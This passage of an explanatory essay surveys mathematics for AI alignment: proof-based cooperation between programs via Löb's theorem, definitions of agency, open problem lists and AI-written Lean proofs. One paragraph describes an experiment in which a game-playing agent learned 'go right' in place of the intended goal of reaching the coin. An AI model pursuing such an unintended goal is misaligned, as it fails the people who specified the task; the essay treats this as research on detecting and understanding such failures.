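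Löb's theorem can also produce pointless defection. In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". They expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, given a large enough limit on proof length, it defects against any opponent. A proof that the program defects would also prove the statement, because an if-then statement is true when its "if" part is false. The program would then find a proof of the statement and defect. The bounded form of Löb's theorem then implies that it does defect.

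Some matches remain unsettled. If an opponent cooperates only because one of its own searches found nothing, FairBot$_k$ can cooperate only after finding a short proof that the search fails. Such a proof would show that the system has no short contradictions, because a contradiction would have let the search succeed. Nobody knows how long the shortest proof of that is. Duclaux and colleagues studied 78 pairings of twelve programs, and 9 of them depend on questions like this.

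Programs can also cooperate without proofs. Levine describes programs that usually run their opponent's code and respond to the result, but occasionally act without running it, so that the chain of simulations ends. Suppose such a program copies its simulated opponent's move 95 per cent of the time and otherwise cooperates without running the simulation. Two copies always cooperate, and the chain is about 20 levels long on average. Supporters of this approach consider it more robust than the argument from Löb's theorem, and it requires only elementary probability.

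Both methods assume that programs can read or run each other's code. In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras instead proposes a wrapper that makes declared commitments binding between agents that can't inspect one another. The wrapper also has a Lean formalisation.

### Missing mathematics or missing definitions?

A serious argument for expecting a new kind of mathematics is that differential equations, though very successful in science, usually explain a system by how its parts affect one another, while a purpose seems to depend on something larger. A drone's rotor is there to keep the drone in the air, and the drone is there to deliver parcels for a company. Category theory looks promising because it characterises an object entirely by its arrows to and from other objects. It began as a tool for topology in the 1940s, and its use in the study of agents is still quite new, so its supporters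 can reasonably expect it to mature.

This argument is very hard to test. Any failure to define agency fits the claim that the right mathematics hasn't arrived, and the claim doesn't describe what that mathematics would look like. The open question about short proofs of contradiction is a much more specific gap. A bound on the length of those proofs could settle matches between programs that people can already describe exactly.

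Critch's list, *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016), supports the view that definitions are missing. Its first problem is "Defining logical control", and he addressed the list to mathematicians, logicians and computer scientists with "a taste for theory-building".

Ten years later, Levine still asks in his survey for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure both in AI systems. He observes that agency seems to increase from a thermostat to a chess engine to a person who revises her own goals, and asks what exactly increases. Without a definition, researchers can still measure the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. By May 2026 this length had reached about sixteen hours for software tasks, but it does not show what the system is trying to do.

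Levine also writes that AI safety needs new mathematics, but his open problems suggest that he mostly means new results. He groups them by existing field, from logic to geometry, and encourages mathematicians to choose one "whose language already feels like home". For example, he asks for an explicit value of $k$ above which two copies of FairBot$_k$ cooperate, because existing theorems prove only that such a value exists.

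Another of Levine's problems is about goals. In an experiment by Langosco and others, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still went right. Levine asks how likely a small network is to learn "go right" instead of "go to the coin" if the coin is elsewhere in a given share of the training games. The answer for the simplest, linear policies depends on how the designers encode the game as numbers, but it is unknown for networks with even two hidden units. Both candidate goals are already explicit, so the problem requires no new definition of a goal, and it may not require a new branch of mathematics either.

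Levine does include a problem that lacks the right definition. Singular learning theory is a statistical theory that measures how many nearby settings of a network's parameters fit the data almost equally well. The usual measure makes sense when training has reached a minimum of the error, but not at the plateaus where training often stalls before then. Levine asks mathematicians to first define a suitable replacement.

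His list is limited evidence about what a theory of agency needs. He wanted problems that working mathematicians could start on without experience in AI safety, so he had little reason to include any that required a new branch of mathematics.

### When AI systems write the proofs

The formalisation by Duclaux and colleagues is about 159,000 lines of Lean, most of which AI agents wrote in about two months. The researchers designed the definitions, the theorem statements and the overall structure. They argue that it doesn't matter who or what wrote a proof, because Lean checks it. Readers still have to decide whether the theorems mean what they appear to mean, and the researchers point them to ten basic definitions for that.

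If AI systems keep making proofs easier to produce, good definitions will become relatively more valuable. Levine gives the example of a tool that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. The proof checker can't detect this, because the mistake is in the specification. The equivalent mistake in a theory of agency would be a correct proof about something called a "goal" that has little to do with what an AI system will pursue.

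Proofs that are easy to produce could also help test a definition by quickly showing that it has absurd consequences. AI systems may soon do more than write proofs. In July 2026 Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote about 200 pages of open problems for Levine in one night. Levine had GPT-5.6 Sol check whether the problems were well posed, unsolved and plausibly relevant to safety, and used those that passed to start a public collection.
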